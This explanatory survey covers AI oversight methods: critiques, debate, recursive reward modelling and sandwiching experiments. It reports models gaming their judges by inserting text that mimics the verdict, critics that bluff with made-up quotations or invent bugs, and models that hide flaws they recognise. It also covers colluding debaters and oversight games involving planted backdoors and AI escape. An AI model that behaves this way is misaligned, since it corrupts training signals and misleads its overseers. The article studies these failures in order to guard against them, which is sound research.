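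A judge can quickly confirm a flaw that a critic has found, but if the critic finds none, the judge has to trust the critic or search the whole output. Even a real flaw may not settle the question the judge has to answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), judges had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who spots the fault may have to solve the problem anyway. Nobody can quickly check a ten-year business forecast, however clearly a critic explains what might be wrong with it.

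### A critic that points out flaws

The simplest aid is a written critique:

1. The policy writes an answer.
2. A critic, which can be a copy of the same model, reads the question and the answer and lists specific faults.
3. The judge checks each listed fault, rejects the mistaken ones and looks for others.
4. The judge's verdict becomes the label.

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a model help people find faults in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked paid judges to write down every fault they could find. Judges with help also saw up to eight critiques, which they could adopt or edit. They found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer. They found something wrong with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without help.

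The extra faults might have been quibbles, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Judges found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the faults found with critiques valid, and 73% of those found without them, so the critiques did not make judges noticeably more gullible. But even with critiques, judges missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and most of the additional faults they found were minor.

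Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise a flawed answer without naming the flaw in a critique. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between recognising flawed answers and explaining what was wrong with them did not clearly shrink. So even when a judge sees no serious objection in a critique, the model that wrote it may have had evidence of one.

McAleese and colleagues extended the method to computer code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, critiques helped people find bugs in model-written code, but the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. A false report wastes the judge's time, and if the judge believes it, a good answer loses its reward.

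### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to give each AI a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In a common version:

1. Two copies of a model receive the same question and opposite answers to defend.
2. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
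4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets the reward.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so that honest argument becomes the best way to win.

In theory, the judge needs to look at very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a form called cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a long calculation, and the other either accepts it or points to a single step that does not follow. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation consists of s simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most

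log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. The logarithm is the length of the pointer, and the other three bits are the result of the disputed step and its two inputs. For about a million steps, that makes 23 bits. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if debate can settle a problem efficiently at all, the number of bits the judge needs grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

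The proof assumes that an honest debater always finds the best move and that the judge never misjudges a step. It also requires steps that a judge can check one at a time, which a calculation has but an essay on housing policy mostly lacks.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results, largely because they differed in what the judge could read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review these experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But the debaters in that study had a source text that the judge could not see. Later that year, a study led by Kenton, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong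 LLMs*, included tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate did not consistently do better than asking the judge for the answer directly.

A judge who has not seen the text can learn something from any accurate quotation, so part of the benefit in Khan's study came from passing on facts. A judge who already has all the facts needs help with reasoning, which is harder to provide. Researchers also often compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. This comparison favored debate because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

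### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues removed both of these advantages. Their judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the adviser in the comparison defended its own answer instead of an assigned one. In their version of debate, one model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as a critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers.

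They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. If 60% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything scores 60% on accuracy but 37.5% on macro-F1, because the judge never identifies a wrong answer.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
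| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the first three rows, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, but this was not true in the last two. The difference in general ability between the two models did not explain the split. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict, while in the other two they did this much less once a critic was present. The share of correct verdicts that gpt-oss-20B had checked for itself fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. It tended to cite the critic's disagreement as evidence without testing it.

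The experiment had only five pairings, two of which met neither condition, so it cannot show which condition matters more. A team can still measure both on its own task before paying for a critic.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings and did not improve the score. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not help on programming, so the benefit came from independent criticism and not just from more text. A team labelling answers can therefore get most of the benefit of debate from one critique. However, all the judges were AI models, and people may use critiques differently.

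In the three successful pairings, the critic helped mainly by getting judges to approve fewer wrong answers, which cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A judge who approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones rewards 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so about 23% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If a critic lowers the false positive rate to 30%, the judge rewards 12 wrong answers out of 66, or about 18%.

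Invented flaws can also make the judge reject more right answers. If the judge approves 80% of right answers instead of 90%, then 12 of 60 rewarded answers are wrong, or 20%, and more than a third of the improvement is lost.

### Training against a critic

Better labels do not guarantee a better policy, because training changes both the answers and the critic. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this by training a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The trained model wrote solutions and, in a second role, criticised them. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each role earned its share of the eight votes, so the critic could gain only at the solver's expense. If six votes went to the solver, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

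In a comparison run without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. For example, it added comments that imitated the judge's own verdict, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them.

With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, which was slightly higher than the lone judge's peak of 72.6%. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer key. Staying near the peak matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because a team without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

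In early trials the critic also wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training with current models would end with the critic exploiting the judge. They had also told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

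When they weakened the judge further, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate, although rebuttals had added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Replies may have helped here because a critic trained to win bluffs more, which makes an answer to its claims more valuable. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics and AI judges, so they don't show how a trained critic would affect a person judging advice or research.

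### Splitting a task into parts

A critique still leaves one person to judge the whole output. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on small jobs that they can judge, then use those assistants to judge larger ones. For a long market analysis, a team might proceed as follows:

1. People judge whether a quoted source supports a claim. The team trains a first assistant on these judgements.
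2. With that assistant checking the sources, people judge whether each section's conclusion follows from its evidence. The team trains a second assistant on these judgements.
3. With both assistants, people judge complete analyses, and their verdicts become the reward for the policy that writes them.

An expert paid $100 an hour who spends five minutes checking each of an analysis's 60 sources would take five hours and cost $500. If the first assistant checks all 60 and the expert rechecks only six, the expert's time falls to half an hour, which costs $50. This saving depends on the first assistant being reliable, and the second assistant learns from judgements that relied on the first assistant's checks.

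Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a related chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They had models of different strengths play four games, fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability, and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

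| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. Debate looks far better than the others only because of that 50% baseline.

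The trends are more encouraging for debate. Stronger models were better judges but not much better at winning debates against an equally strong opponent. In the code game, general ability helped the model that planted faults more than the model that looked for them, mostly because stronger models more often planted a fault that worked.

A chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so three steps at 90% each give 73%. Smaller steps can still be worthwhile because each overseer then faces a weaker opponent. But Engels and colleagues calculate that one step is usually best when the overseen model has the advantage even against an equally capable overseer. They tested only single steps, and warn that mistakes at one step may make mistakes at the next more or less likely.

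### Sandwiching: testing help before relying on it

Researchers cannot measure whether help for human judges works if nobody knows the right answers to the tasks. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra suggested testing it on tasks where the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. Non-experts judge with the AI's help, and researchers score their verdicts against the experts'. If the method works, the non-experts should judge almost as well as the experts without consulting them.

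In the first such experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) notes that they did better than either unaided people or the model alone, although the method was very simple.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found a less impressive explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when they talked with the model for longer. They may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy does better than either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other does not, but its advantage shrinks as models know more. It also doesn't require anyone to notice when the model is wrong.

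Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions, three of which the AI had answered correctly beforehand. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, but accepting the AI's original answer every time would have scored 75%. A sandwiching test therefore also needs to compare the score of people using the AI with the AI's own score.

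Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not clearly improve their overall score, but they did better on the questions the AI had got wrong, which matter most to an overseer. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

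Two other studies gave human judges full debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technical subjects that most of them knew little about.

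| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | Conversation with an AI | 55% | 71% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both debate studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The results therefore show that a second adviser protects people from a misleading one, but not that debate beats an adviser who tries to be right. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

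Judges' accuracy after a debate is still low for a training signal. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges were wrong 42% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not help. Keeping only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0% in a pooled sample, but it leaves the uncertain answers without a label.

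Debate helped weaker AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Replacing people with cheap AI judges could therefore remove the benefit of debate. But human judges are expensive. Sessions in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, so at $100 an hour each label would cost about $18, and 20,000 labels would cost about $367,000.

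### The main objections

Sceptics worry that debate rewards persuasion more than truth. This happens with a single adviser. Khan and colleagues found that stronger advisers won more agreement and made judges less accurate, as Recchia and colleagues recount. Defenders reply that an opponent can expose the falsehood, and that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the same study. But this requires the judge to recognise a good rebuttal, and the critics that learned to bluff show that some judges do not. Two debaters could also cooperate to deceive the judge, as Engels and colleagues note. Rewarding each debater only when the other loses discourages this but may not prevent it.

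Using a varied panel of judges may help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. With different models on the panel, they were more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a right one (11.1%).

Another objection is that some arguments, which researchers call obfuscated arguments, are too tangled to check. A dishonest debater might present a hundred plausible steps, one of them false, arranged so that even an honest opponent of equal ability cannot find the false one, and cross-examination then fails. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the mistake. This is a theoretical result about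 idealised debaters. In practice, a judge can refuse to reward an argument that nobody can check, but this will also penalise honest answers to difficult questions.

Dividing a task can also cause judges to miss errors that appear only when the parts are compared. Each section of a market analysis may be sound by itself, even though one gives prices in dollars and another treats them as euros. Small mistakes also add up. If a judge assesses each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 67%. A team can reduce the risk by having a critic look only for conflicts between parts, and by paying experts to judge a random sample of complete outputs. The team can also use the sample to estimate how many errors the divided process misses.

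### Use in practice, and a trial

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Recent research from inside a laboratory is consistent with this, as Kenton and colleagues trained their Gemini model as an experiment and call the result an early step. Laboratories may use methods they have not published. They do use simpler aids, such as the tools that summarised training transcripts for Anthropic's reviewers.

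Before using a critic, a team can test it on outputs that the team can verify as right or wrong. Some judges assess the outputs alone and others with the critic's help, and the team also records how often the critic's own verdict is right. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in the false positive rate from 40% to 30%, the team needs about 350 wrong outputs in each condition. Adding an equal number of right outputs brings the total to 1,400 judgements, which would cost about $23,000 at ten minutes of expert time each. If the critic alone does as well as the judges who used it, the team should find out whether those judges are checking its claims or just repeating them.
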